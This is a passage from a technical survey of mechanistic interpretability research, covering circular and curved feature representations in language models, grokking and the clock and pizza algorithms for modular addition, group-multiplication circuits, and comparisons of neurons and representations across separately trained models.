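So multidimensional features take part in the calculation, but in Llama-3.1-8B they are not the ones we would expect from the calendar. Feucht and colleagues studied only this model and only forward addition, so Mistral 7B may work differently.

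### A circle still lies in a plane

Defenders of the linear representation hypothesis reply that a circle is linear in the relevant sense, because it lies in a flat plane, a linear probe can find that plane, and every point on the circle corresponds to a direction from the centre. Engels and colleagues agree, and say that "linear" in their title refers only to single dimensions.

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, write the wider hypothesis as

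$$\Psi(x) = \sum_{f} \rho_f(x)\, v_f(x), \qquad v_f(x) \in V_f$$

where $\Psi(x)$ is the activation vector, $\rho_f(x)$ is how strongly feature $f$ is present, and $v_f(x)$ is a vector of length one in the feature's own subspace $V_f$. In the older hypothesis, $v_f$ is the same for every input. Here it can move around within $V_f$, and its position gives the feature's value. This form survives the weekday circle, while the claim that every feature has one fixed direction does not.

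One could still defend the older claim by counting the days as seven features with seven directions, but this would leave out their order around the circle. Projecting onto Tuesday's direction gives 1 for Tuesday, 0.62 for Monday and Wednesday, and negative numbers for the rest, so a neuron with a suitable threshold can pick out Tuesday. Seven unrelated features squeezed into two dimensions could form the same heptagon, much like the pentagon in the toy model of superposition. But there are 360 different ways to order seven points around a circle, and the models use the order of the calendar.

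The difference matters for steering. On a regular heptagon, the point halfway between Monday and Thursday is less than a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge, where there is no day. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) compared the straight route between two days with a route along a curve fitted to Llama 3.1 8B's average activations for each day. Along the curve, the model's answer changed from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn, but on the straight route it jumped between days that are not neighbours. Over four tasks, outputs on the straight route were on average 2.8 times as far from the model's normal range of outputs as those along the curve.

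They also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs change smoothly, and found ones that lay closer to the curve than to the straight line. These experiments used layer 28 of 32, which is so near the output that some match between activations and answers is to be expected. Both routes end at the same point, so a straight line is good enough for someone who only wants to change Monday to Thursday.

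### Where the curves come from

These shapes may come from the training text. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that the winding shapes for months and years also appear in word2vec, an early method that learns a vector for each word from the words that occur near it. The explanation is a symmetry in how often words occur together. For two months, this depends mostly on how far apart they are in the year, not on which months they are.

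The step from this symmetry to a circle is short. Let $C_{ij} = f(i-j)$ be the table of counts for months $i$ and $j$, where $f$ depends only on the size of the gap, counted around the year. Then for each whole number $k$,

$$\sum_j C_{ij}\cos\frac{2\pi k j}{12} = \lambda_k \cos\frac{2\pi k i}{12}$$

and the same equation with the same $\lambda_k$ holds for the sine. The cosine and sine are therefore equally useful for compressing the table. A method that keeps one such pair places the months on a circle, and keeping further pairs makes the circle ripple through extra dimensions. Modell and colleagues found such ripples when they plotted the circles of Engels and colleagues in three dimensions instead of two.

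If word statistics alone can produce a circle, finding one in a model is weak evidence that the model uses it to compute. This would also explain how GPT-2 could have the circles but still fail the questions.

Curves may be useful in themselves, though. Modell and colleagues point out that a layer can compute more with one weighted sum from a curve than from a straight line. Suppose a neuron should respond to the 1950s but not to earlier or later decades. No weighted sum of the year $z$ alone peaks in the 1950s. If the network stores both $z$ and $z^2$, the years lie on a curve, and $-(z-1955)^2$, which peaks in 1955, is a weighted sum of the two plus a constant.

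They also argue that distances along a curve reflect how far apart the model treats the values. In GPT-2 the years of the twentieth century lie in the right order but not at equal distances. A scale of $\log(2019 - \text{year})$ fits well, with a correlation of 0.99. It spreads out the years closest to 2019, when GPT-2 came out, so the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. The researchers chose this scale after equal spacing had failed, so it needs testing on a model with a different release date.

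In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared several shapes that a model's activations might form for dates, durations, times of day and other expressions of time. For each shape, they looked for a linear projection of the activations in which the distances between points matched those in the shape. The best matches were circles, lines and clusters. These were similar across three families of models but changed with the question that followed. Adding noise to the subspaces that held the shapes made the models' answers worse, while the same noise in random subspaces had almost no effect. This is good evidence that the models use those subspaces, but weaker evidence that the shape matters, because the noise would also destroy information stored there in some other form.

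### How a model knows when a line is full

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives better evidence that a model uses a curve in its computation. It examines how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku continues text with a fixed line width, such as old emails. The model has to predict a line break whenever the next word would not fit, but its input contains no character counts. In the main example, the current line has 42 characters, the limit is 50 and the next word needs 10.

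The model first counts the characters since the last line break. Several attention heads in the first two layers each make a rough estimate from the number and length of the tokens, and their outputs add up to a more precise estimate. The resulting activations, averaged for each count from 1 to 150, form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. A linear probe still predicts the count from the activations very well ($R^2 = 0.985$), so a probe's success does not prove that a quantity lies along a line.

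The model also stores the width of earlier lines on a similar curve, at the line-break tokens. It compares the two curves using attention heads, which score how well the vector at the current token matches the vectors at earlier tokens. If the count $i$ and the width $k$ each lay along a single direction, the score would be proportional to $i \times k$. With 45 characters written, the product is 2,250 for a line of 50 and 3,600 for a line of 80, so the head would respond more strongly to the line with more room left.

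On a curve, the head's weights can rotate one set of positions relative to the other. In the simplest case, a circle, the score is

$$\cos(\theta_k - \theta_i - \delta)$$

where $\theta_i$ and $\theta_k$ are the angles for the count and the width. The score is highest when the width exceeds the count by a fixed amount, which $\delta$ sets. Such a head detects that the end of the line is near, whatever the width. One head gives only a rough reading (the first that the researchers examined responds about equally to 5 and 17 characters remaining), so the model combines several heads with different offsets.

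In the last step, the model compares the number of characters remaining with the length of the next word. Late in the network, it represents these two numbers in nearly perpendicular subspaces, and a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it doesn't.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the account by intervening on the model. Removing the six-dimensional subspace harmed predictions of line breaks much more than other predictions. Replacing its contents with the average for a different count changed whether the model broke the line. They also found that some of the heads attend to the characters "@@", which mark positions in listings of code changes. Inserting "@@" into ordinary text diverted those heads' attention and disrupted the line break.

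The wider linear hypothesis still fits this case well, because the curves lie in small subspaces, the attention heads rotate them with matrices, and the final decision is linear. The older view of features as single directions is also workable, since ten dictionary features, each active over a range of counts, reproduce the curve closely. Gurnee and colleagues consider both descriptions correct but say that using separate features carries a "complexity tax", because it breaks a simple rotation into many small interactions. However, they found the curve only by using those features to work out where to look, after their first attempts with one-dimensional probes had failed.

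It's less clear how general the mechanism is. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for similar curves in three open models on four tasks, including bracket depth and indentation. They found the curves where a single token reveals the quantity. Where the model had to combine information from several positions or infer the quantity from the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape. The rotation was also 4 to 10 times stronger in Qwen3-4B.

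### Storing a sequence by size

Features that lie on circles or curves still have their own subspaces, but in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) found networks whose features do not. They trained recurrent networks with 48 to 1,024 units to read and then repeat sequences of up to nine tokens, drawn at random from a set of 30. Each network had to store the whole sequence in one vector.

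The smallest networks use the same direction for a token wherever it occurs and encode its position in the length of the vector. Suppose tokens $a$ and $b$ have vectors at right angles, scaled by 1 in the first position and 0.1 in the second. The sequence "ab" becomes $a + 0.1b$, and "ba" becomes $b + 0.1a$. To repeat the sequence, the network outputs the token with the largest component, subtracts that component, and does the same with what remains. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network has to peel off one layer to reach the next.

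No direction in this code shows whether the second token is $a$. Along $a$'s direction, the four possible sequences have these values:

| Sequence | aa | ab | ba | bb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of $a$ | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Is the second token $a$? | yes | no | yes | no |

The answers alternate, so no threshold separates them. The strength of $b$ is always 1.1 minus the strength of $a$, so it doesn't help.

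The researchers tested three accounts by using each to swap tokens in the stored vector, then checking whether the network repeated the altered sequence.

| Account behind the edit | 64 units | 128 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0% | 1% | 91% | 100% |
| A subspace for each pair of neighbouring tokens | 1% | 54% | 100% | 100% |
| Position stored by size | 87% | 89% | 95% | 94% |

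The size-based edits in the bottom row also work in the largest networks, which have a separate subspace for each position, so a successful edit does not by itself show which code a network uses. The case for onions in the small networks also rests on the failure of both linear accounts and on the networks' input gates. In a 64-unit network, all the gates close together gradually, which shrinks each new token a little more than the last. In the largest network, different gates close abruptly at different positions.

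A shortage of dimensions probably explains the difference. Thirty tokens in nine positions make 270 combinations, far more than the 64 dimensions available. Superposition would not help much, because it relies on few features being active at once, and here up to nine are. If the directions were random, the eight other tokens would add interference of about $\sqrt{8/64} \approx 0.35$ to each reading. An onion needs only 30 distinguishable directions.

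This result refutes the strong form of the hypothesis even in its multidimensional version, since several features share one subspace and differ only in size, but it does not refute the weak form. Chris Olah, one of the hypothesis's main defenders, had argued in 2024 that circles matter little to it but that a truly nonlinear code would mean going "back to the drawing board". An onion in a small recurrent network is hardly enough for that, because the network can access its features only in a fixed order and Csordás and colleagues have not shown that transformers use one. They suspect that large language models might, because those models also have to fit an enormous number of features into a small residual stream.

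### Who bites whom

Summing concept vectors loses the order of words in a sentence, just as it loses the order of numbers in a sequence, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" would have the same vector. Language models easily distinguish such sentences, so they must store which word has which role. Researchers call the question of how they do this the binding problem.

The outer products that Zhang and McCoy propose solve it by tying each word (the filler) to its role. Take $(1,0)$ for "dog" and $(0,1)$ for "man", and likewise $(1,0)$ for the subject and $(0,1)$ for the object. Leaving out the verb, which is the same in both sentences, the two sums are

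$$\text{dog bites man} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{man bites dog} = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Multiplying either table by the subject's role vector gives its subject, which is $(1,0)$ ("dog") for the first table and $(0,1)$ ("man") for the second.

Zhang and McCoy studied small recurrent networks that copy or reverse number sequences. When they replaced a network's stored vector with one built from the fitted formula, the network still produced the right output 99.97% of the time. The formula fits ordinary language models less closely, so they could contain a lot of structure it doesn't capture. Zhang and McCoy also used the formula to derive probes and activation patches, which worked about as well as the usual kinds.

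If this account is right, the activation is still a sum of fixed directions, so the additive part of the hypothesis survives. But "dog" no longer has one direction. It has one as a subject and another as an object, and the overlap between two bound pairs is

$$(f \otimes r)\cdot(f' \otimes r') = (f\cdot f')\,(r \cdot r')$$

When the roles are at right angles, this is zero even if the word is the same. A probe trained to detect "dog" as a subject could then miss every case where "dog" is an object. Treating each pair as a separate concept would preserve the older hypothesis but hide what "dog" as a subject and "dog" as an object have in common.

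The larger recurrent networks of Csordás and colleagues fit this format, with positions as roles. A simplified onion representation fits it too, except that each role is a single number, such as 1 or 0.1, instead of a vector. Two numbers are never linearly independent, so no linear map can recover every filler, and the small networks have to peel off one token at a time.

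## Networks that learn modular addition, and whether they learn the same algorithm

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on modular addition, which keeps only the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number, the modulus. Clocks use modulus 12, so nine o'clock plus five hours is two o'clock. The transformer adds by rotation, whereas the much larger Llama-3.1-8B does not add months by rotating around a circle of twelve.

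Nanda and colleagues trained the transformer to add modulo 113. It had a single layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and nothing in its input indicated that 5 comes after 4. The training data covered 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon answered all of those correctly but did badly on the rest. Its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. Researchers call such late generalisation grokking. Memorised answers can't explain success on unseen pairs, so the network must have found some method of adding.

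### Adding numbers by adding angles

The network turns each number into a point on a circle, $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$. The angle per step is $w = 2\pi k/113$, where the whole number $k$ is the frequency. It then computes the point for the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa \cos wb - \sin wa \sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa \cos wb + \cos wa \sin wb$$

Finally, it gives every possible answer $c$ a score, or logit, of $\cos w(a+b-c)$. This score is largest when $c$ equals $a+b$ modulo 113.

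On a twelve-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees. Nine is at 270 degrees, with coordinates $(0, -1)$, and five is at 150 degrees, with coordinates $(-0.87, 0.5)$. The identities give

$$\cos = 0 \times (-0.87) - (-1) \times 0.5 = 0.5, \qquad \sin = (-1) \times (-0.87) + 0 \times 0.5 = 0.87$$

The point $(0.5, 0.87)$ is at 60 degrees, which is two o'clock. The answer 2 gets a logit of 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, gets −1.

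With 113 numbers on the circle and $k = 1$, the neighbours would score 0.998, only slightly below the right answer's score of 1. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Consecutive numbers are between 45 and 166 degrees apart on these circles. If all five circles count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

### Evidence from weights and ablations

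Nanda and colleagues found the circles by taking a Fourier transform of the weights, which splits any pattern into waves. The matrix that turns input numbers into vectors contained only six large frequencies, and later parts of the network used five of them. Ten directions in the MLP's activations, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies, account for nearly all of the map from neurons to logits. Projecting the activations onto those directions gives approximately the cosines and sines of $w(a+b)$, which explain 93 to 98% of the variance in the projections. A sum of five cosines, one for each frequency, explains 95% of the variance in the logits.

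The ablation results are consistent with these fits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits clearly increased the error, while removing all the other frequencies together reduced it by 70%. Removing the ten directions from the MLP's activations made the network perform worse than giving every answer the same probability.

Modular addition provides the strongest support for legibility among the cases so far. The proposed algorithm fits in three lines and covers the whole path from input to output, whereas the curve detectors of InceptionV1 are only one part of a large network.

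Some gaps remain. About 15% of the neurons did not fit a single frequency well. Nanda and colleagues showed that the MLP's output contains the products in the identities, but they did not fully explain how ReLU neurons, which cannot multiply directly, produce them. The formula is also not an exact account of the network, even though it makes fewer errors, because it leaves out the remaining 5% of the logits' variance. The researchers could treat that 5% as noise because they knew the right answers.

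The network was easier to analyse than a language model because it is tiny, does one task and has no layer normalisation, and the researchers could test every possible input. Mathematicians had also worked out the theory of waves on a circle long before, so the researchers already had good terms for describing what they found. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual effort.

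### What changes before the accuracy jumps

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could trace its development during training with two measures. *Restricted loss* is the error when only the five frequencies the final network uses are kept in the logits, so it measures how well the algorithm works alone. *Excluded loss* is the error on the training pairs when those frequencies are removed, so it measures how well memorised answers work alone.

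For the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, although the error on unseen pairs hardly changed. The circuit was forming, but the memorised answers still interfered with it. They faded between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, and the network started to answer unseen pairs correctly. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, probably drove the change, because the circuit needs smaller weights than the memorised answers. Without weight decay or another such constraint, the networks did not grok.

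Both measures use the frequencies of the finished network, so nobody could have used them beforehand to predict when accuracy would jump.

*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) describes an extreme case of hidden progress. Networks trained on many wrong labels got only 0.40% of answers right. The researchers measured the phase of each neuron's waves (how far each wave is shifted) and used these phases to build an idealised network, which got 95.8% right. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already present. But the researchers supplied the algorithm and took only the phases from the trained network, so that network may have learned the right phases without yet combining them properly.

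None of this explains why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a solution made of waves could exist without training reaching it, and that an earlier theory of training assumed the waves from the start. The paper instead tries to derive the waves from statistics of the training data.

### From clocks to shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two and a way to undo each one. The 120 ways to shuffle five items form another. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks on seven groups to see whether the networks would all learn the same algorithm.

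They proposed an algorithm that works for any group. It relies on what mathematicians call a representation, which assigns a matrix $\rho(a)$ to each element $a$ so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: $\rho(a)\rho(b) = \rho(ab)$. The network would look up the two matrices, multiply them and give each possible answer $c$ the logit

$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

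where tr, the trace, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The logit is largest when $c = ab$, because the product is then the identity matrix. For a clock, the matrices are rotations and the trace is $2\cos w(a+b-c)$, so the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues is a special case. Each frequency corresponds to one irreducible representation, meaning one that does not break down into smaller ones.

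Chughtai and colleagues found signs of this algorithm in every network they examined. But when they trained 50 networks on shuffles of five items, changing only the random starting point, the networks used different representations. Most combined a one-dimensional representation with a four-dimensional one, while some used other representations or a larger number of them. The networks also learned their representations in different orders. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds here only in its weak form. They still hoped for a "periodic table" of possible parts, with each network containing its own subset.

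Which representations a network learns may be less arbitrary than it looked. The theory in *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) predicts that networks learn lower-dimensional representations first. The effect is slight when a network combines only two elements, as in the 2023 experiments, and grows with longer sequences. The theory predicts the order of learning, but not which representations a given network will end up with. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an overview of open problems for mathematicians, notes that researchers still find this out only after training.

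### Two readings of the same kind of network

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on shuffles with the same architecture and concluded instead that the network multiplies matrices only in the one-dimensional case, where the matrices are single numbers. In their account, the network's neurons sort shuffles into classes called cosets, such as the class of all shuffles that move the item in position 5 to position 1.

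Suppose a neuron tests whether two shuffles in a row make that move. The first shuffle moves the item from position 5 to some position $m$, and the second fills position 1 from some position $n$. The pair makes the move exactly when $m = n$. The neuron adds one number for $m$ to another for $n$:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First shuffle moves the item there | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
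| Second shuffle takes an item from there | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

If both positions are 2, the sum is $-2 + 2 = 0$. If the first is 2 and the second is 4, the sum is $-4$. ReLU turns both sums into zero, so this neuron's output alone does not distinguish the two cases. A neuron with the opposite signs outputs 4 in the second case and zero in the first. With 25 such tests, one for each starting position and destination, the network can identify the combined shuffle.

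On this account, each pair of neurons computes an absolute value, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value should improve the network, even though it was not trained with that function. Stander and colleagues tried this on 128 networks, and the error fell. Flipping the signs for both shuffles left accuracy at 100%, while flipping them for only one reduced it to zero. Removing the neurons that did not follow cosets changed the accuracy of only two of the 128 networks, by no more than two percentage points.

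Most of the evidence from Chughtai and colleagues fits both readings. The logits follow the trace of a matrix product, but Stander and colleagues proved that the number of cosets two shuffles share also follows that trace. Chughtai and colleagues' best evidence for matrices was that they recovered them almost exactly from the neurons after a change of coordinates. However, numbers that record cosets can span the same space as the matrix entries, so a change of coordinates could produce the matrices even if the network never used them.

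The interventions make cosets the better explanation, but *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes a further structure, called the ρ-set circuit. Careful researchers can disagree even about a network with one hidden layer and a task that mathematicians fully understand, so a plausible account of a circuit in a language model needs at least as much testing.

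The two readings also disagree about when two networks have learned different circuits. Some neurons sort shuffles by a subgroup equivalent to the symmetries of a pentagon. These neurons line up with one representation in some runs and with another in other runs. The matrix account would treat the two cases as different circuits, but Stander and colleagues observe that the neurons behave identically in both.

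### The clock and the pizza

Earlier work suggested that networks trained on the same task all learned the same method, even if it was unclear how best to describe it. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) challenged this using networks that add modulo 59. It called the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues the "clock" and reported a different one, the "pizza", in transformers with constant attention.

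The difference comes from how easily each network can multiply. Ordinary attention multiplies a weight computed from the tokens by a vector from one of them, which helps with the products in the trigonometric identities. Constant attention only adds the two vectors, so the network has to rely on its ReLU neurons, which compute absolute values easily.

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points on the circle. For 9 and 5 this is $(-0.43, -0.25)$, which lies towards seven o'clock. Seven is halfway between the two inputs, so doubling it gives their sum, 14, which is two o'clock. Other pairs with the same answer, such as 1 and 1, have midpoints towards one o'clock, and doubling also gives 2. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the circle, hence the name.

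To double the angle, the network can use the approximation $|\cos t| - |\sin t| \approx \cos 2t$. With the midpoint written as $(x, y)$, it computes

$$|x| - |y| = 0.18, \qquad \frac{|x+y| - |x-y|}{\sqrt{2}} = 0.35$$

The point $(0.18, 0.35)$ is at about 63 degrees, and the nearest hour is two.

This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the answers are 8 and 10. The logits show this weakness as an extra factor:

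$$\text{clock: } \cos w(a+b-c), \qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos \frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big| \cos w(a+b-c)$$

In a network with constant attention, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the logits from a single circle, while the clock formula explained about 75%. The network's accuracy rose from 33% with one circle to 91% with three, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are not opposite on the others. A network with ordinary attention reached 100% accuracy with three circles.

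Zhong and colleagues then mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention rose, the networks switched from the pizza algorithm to the clock algorithm at a fairly sharp boundary, and wider networks switched at a higher share. If the two are different algorithms, even the weak form of universality fails when the architecture changes.

### One method behind both

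McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the clock and the pizza are two ways to carry out one algorithm. They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of links, which is the same algorithm whichever data structure holds the list of places to visit.

The networks' shared method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which splits a modulus into factors that have no common divisor. For a 12-hour clock, the factors are 3 and 4. The sum 9 + 5 = 14 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so the answer is 2, 5, 8 or 11. It also leaves remainder 2 when divided by 4, so the answer must be 2, 6 or 10, and only 2 is on both lists.

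A prime such as 59 has no factors besides 1 and itself, so the networks use approximate versions of these lists. Each neuron's input is roughly a wave in $a$ plus a wave in $b$ of the same frequency, so the neuron is active when the answer falls within one arc of that frequency's circle. The arc contains different numbers for each frequency, and the answer is where the arcs overlap.

The method needs few frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved a bound for randomly chosen frequencies. For modulus 113, it implies that four frequencies have at least a 50% chance of scoring the right answer above every other answer by more than a tenth of the right answer's score. For a modulus of a million, twelve would be enough. In all three kinds of trained network they studied (clocks, pizzas and plain MLPs), the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. When the modulus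 was 66, the networks favoured frequencies that divide 66 exactly.

MLPs with a single hidden layer and no trainable input vectors are an exception. They learn all the available frequencies, which number about half the modulus. Adding a layer or trainable input vectors reduces the number they learn to a handful. McCracken and colleagues discovered this effect but do not yet know why it happens.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and dispute that the clock and the pizza differ much even in detail. They trained 703 networks of each of four kinds and reexamined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both published networks, the inputs to the MLP neurons for one frequency formed the same flat disc, the shape that adding two points on a circle produces. They argue that a pure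 clock, in which attention alone finds the angle of the sum, does not occur in practice.

This contradicts Zhong and colleagues' account of what attention does, but not Nanda and colleagues' algorithm, in which attention and the MLP together compute the products. Two networks can also start from the same disc and still produce different patterns of logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) applied one of the tests from the 2023 dispute, which measures how little the right answer's logit depends on the distance between the two inputs. Zhong and colleagues had reported 0.17 for a pizza network and 0.85 for a clock network. New networks that add modulo 31 scored between 0.976 and 0.990 under every training rule, so their outputs look like those of a clock.

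### How closely two networks have to match

Whether these networks learn the same algorithm depends on how much detail the comparison includes.

| What has to match | Result for modular addition |
|---|---|
| The answers | Match in all fully trained networks, by definition |
| The general method of narrowing down the answer with waves | Matches in the architectures that McCracken and colleagues tested |
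| The way the network combines the two inputs | Disputed between Zhong and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
| The particular frequencies | Differ from one random start to another |

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes this trade-off. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if the sets of networks that could implement them are equivalent. The more an interpretation leaves out, the more networks can implement it. "It adds modulo 113" leaves out how the network computes the sum and is true of every accurate network, so universality at that level is trivial.

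The claim that these networks share an abstract method is interesting only if it rules something out. It rules out a network that memorises all the answers, and it predicts how the number of frequencies grows. But to know which weights to edit in a particular network, a researcher still has to find that network's own frequencies and work out how it combines them.

Experiments on other tasks also found similarities between networks whose circuits or weights differed. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translated small transformers into programs in RASP, a language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. Two networks trained from different random starts sometimes yielded the same program even when their circuits differed. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compared three transformers that had learned to predict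 a simple random process with four states. Their weights had little in common, but each relied on a three-dimensional subspace that was necessary and sufficient for the task, and all three subspaces encoded the process in the same way up to a change of coordinates.

Researchers can also miss a shared method by analysing a network in the wrong variables, as with the colours of discs in Othello-GPT. Researchers in 2024 reported that networks trained on modular multiplication use all frequencies, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) finds a clock in such networks too, once the numbers are reordered. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3, and multiplying two powers adds their exponents. For example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so their product is $3^5$, which is 5 modulo 7. A network can therefore multiply by placing the exponents on a circle and adding angles.

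The same might be true of the networks that Zhong and colleagues excluded from their comparison. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and at most 12% of the deeper ones did. In others, the numbers lay along a line or a looping three-dimensional curve. Such loops can come from waves of several frequencies, so some of these networks may use a known method but arrange the numbers differently. Zhong and colleagues left a detailed analysis of these networks to future work.

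## Separately trained models compared

Researchers could compare the algorithms of modular addition networks because they had largely worked out what each one computes. Nobody can work this out for a large image or language model, so researchers give two models the same inputs and compare their activations. They can match single neurons or compare the overall arrangement of the activation vectors, and they find much more similarity with the second method.

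### Matching neurons one by one

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers on ImageNet with the same design but different random starting weights. All four were almost equally accurate. Reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights leaves the output unchanged, so a neuron's position can't identify its counterpart in another network. The researchers instead looked for counterparts by correlating each neuron's activations with those of every neuron in the same layer of another network.

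Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts, but others had none with a correlation above 0.5. The share without one was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth.

A neuron without a counterpart may still carry information that the other network has. One network might use six neurons for human faces where another uses five. Li and colleagues therefore tried to predict each neuron from a weighted sum of a few neurons in the other network. This worked fairly well in the first two layers, using an average of about five neurons per prediction in the first and two or three in the second. In the deeper layers, even sums over many neurons predicted poorly, and the researchers did not know why. They concluded that the networks share small subspaces but divide them among neurons differently.

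Language models show even less agreement between neurons. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights. Over 100 million tokens, they found each neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in each of the other four models. With tens of thousands of candidates, some correlations will be high by luck, so they subtracted a baseline:

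$$\text{excess}_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\Big(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar\rho_{i,j}^{\,m}\Big)$$

Here $\rho_{i,j}^{m}$ is the correlation between neuron $i$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, and $\bar\rho$ is the same correlation after the researchers mixed each layer's neurons with a random matrix that is roughly a rotation. A high excess therefore means that the neuron itself recurs, not just the space spanned by its layer's neurons.

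Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) passed. The share was about 4% in the smaller GPT-2 and 1.3% in Pythia-160M, another small language model. They compared models with the same architecture and data, the most favourable conditions for finding matches, so models that differ in more than their seed would probably share fewer neurons.

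### What the universal neurons do

Most of the universal neurons were easy to interpret. The most common kind responds to one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have their own neuron. Others respond to a comma just before the current token, to the position in the text, to plurals, or to a topic such as medicine. The universal neurons fire rarely but strongly, as we would expect of neurons that each detect a single feature.

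In the later layers, nearly all of these neurons raise or lower the probability of a related group of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. A few neurons, not all of them found by the correlation test, have less obvious functions. One in the last layer has large weights but barely changes which token is most likely. It lengthens the residual stream vector, and layer normalisation then shrinks everything else in that vector, which spreads probability more evenly across tokens. Another effectively switches off an attention head by making it attend to the first token of the text, which contributes very little.

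A later paper, *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), reports that universal neurons appear early in training and that more than 80% stay universal from one checkpoint to the next. Ablating them significantly increases the model's error, so the model depends on them.

Gurnee and colleagues take the small share of universal neurons as further evidence that neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes. If features are directions spread over many neurons, two models could have the same features but few matching neurons. But if Cammarata is right that neurons are already clean, and this is also true in language models, the low share is harder to reconcile with the strong form of universality. Models trained on the same text would then mostly develop different parts, or at least divide the same concepts differently.

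### Comparing who is near whom

The best-known case for convergence ignores neurons altogether. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, describe a model by its kernel, the table of similarities between every pair of inputs:

$$K(i,j) = \langle f(x_i), f(x_j)\rangle$$

where $f(x_i)$ is the model's vector for input $i$. Rotating all the vectors leaves this table unchanged, so it doesn't matter which neurons the model uses. Researchers can even compare a model that has seen only images with one that has seen only text, by giving photographs to the first and their captions to the second.

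The measure that Huh and colleagues prefer is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each item, they list the $k$ most similar items in each model and count how many are on both lists:

$$s = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|\mathcal{N}^{\text{image}}_k(i) \cap \mathcal{N}^{\text{text}}_k(i)|}{k}$$

Suppose we have five captioned photographs and $k$ is 2. The image model groups animals by appearance, so it puts the poodle near the sheep, while the language model puts the poodle near other dogs.

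| Item | Nearest two photographs | Nearest two captions | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | husky, cow | husky, poodle | ½ |
| Husky | wolf, cow | poodle, wolf | ½ |
| Poodle | sheep, cow | husky, wolf | 0 |
| Sheep | poodle, cow | cow, poodle | 1 |
| Cow | sheep, poodle | sheep, poodle | 1 |

The average overlap is 0.6, which is 0.1 above chance. Each item has only four possible neighbours, so two random lists would overlap by half on average.

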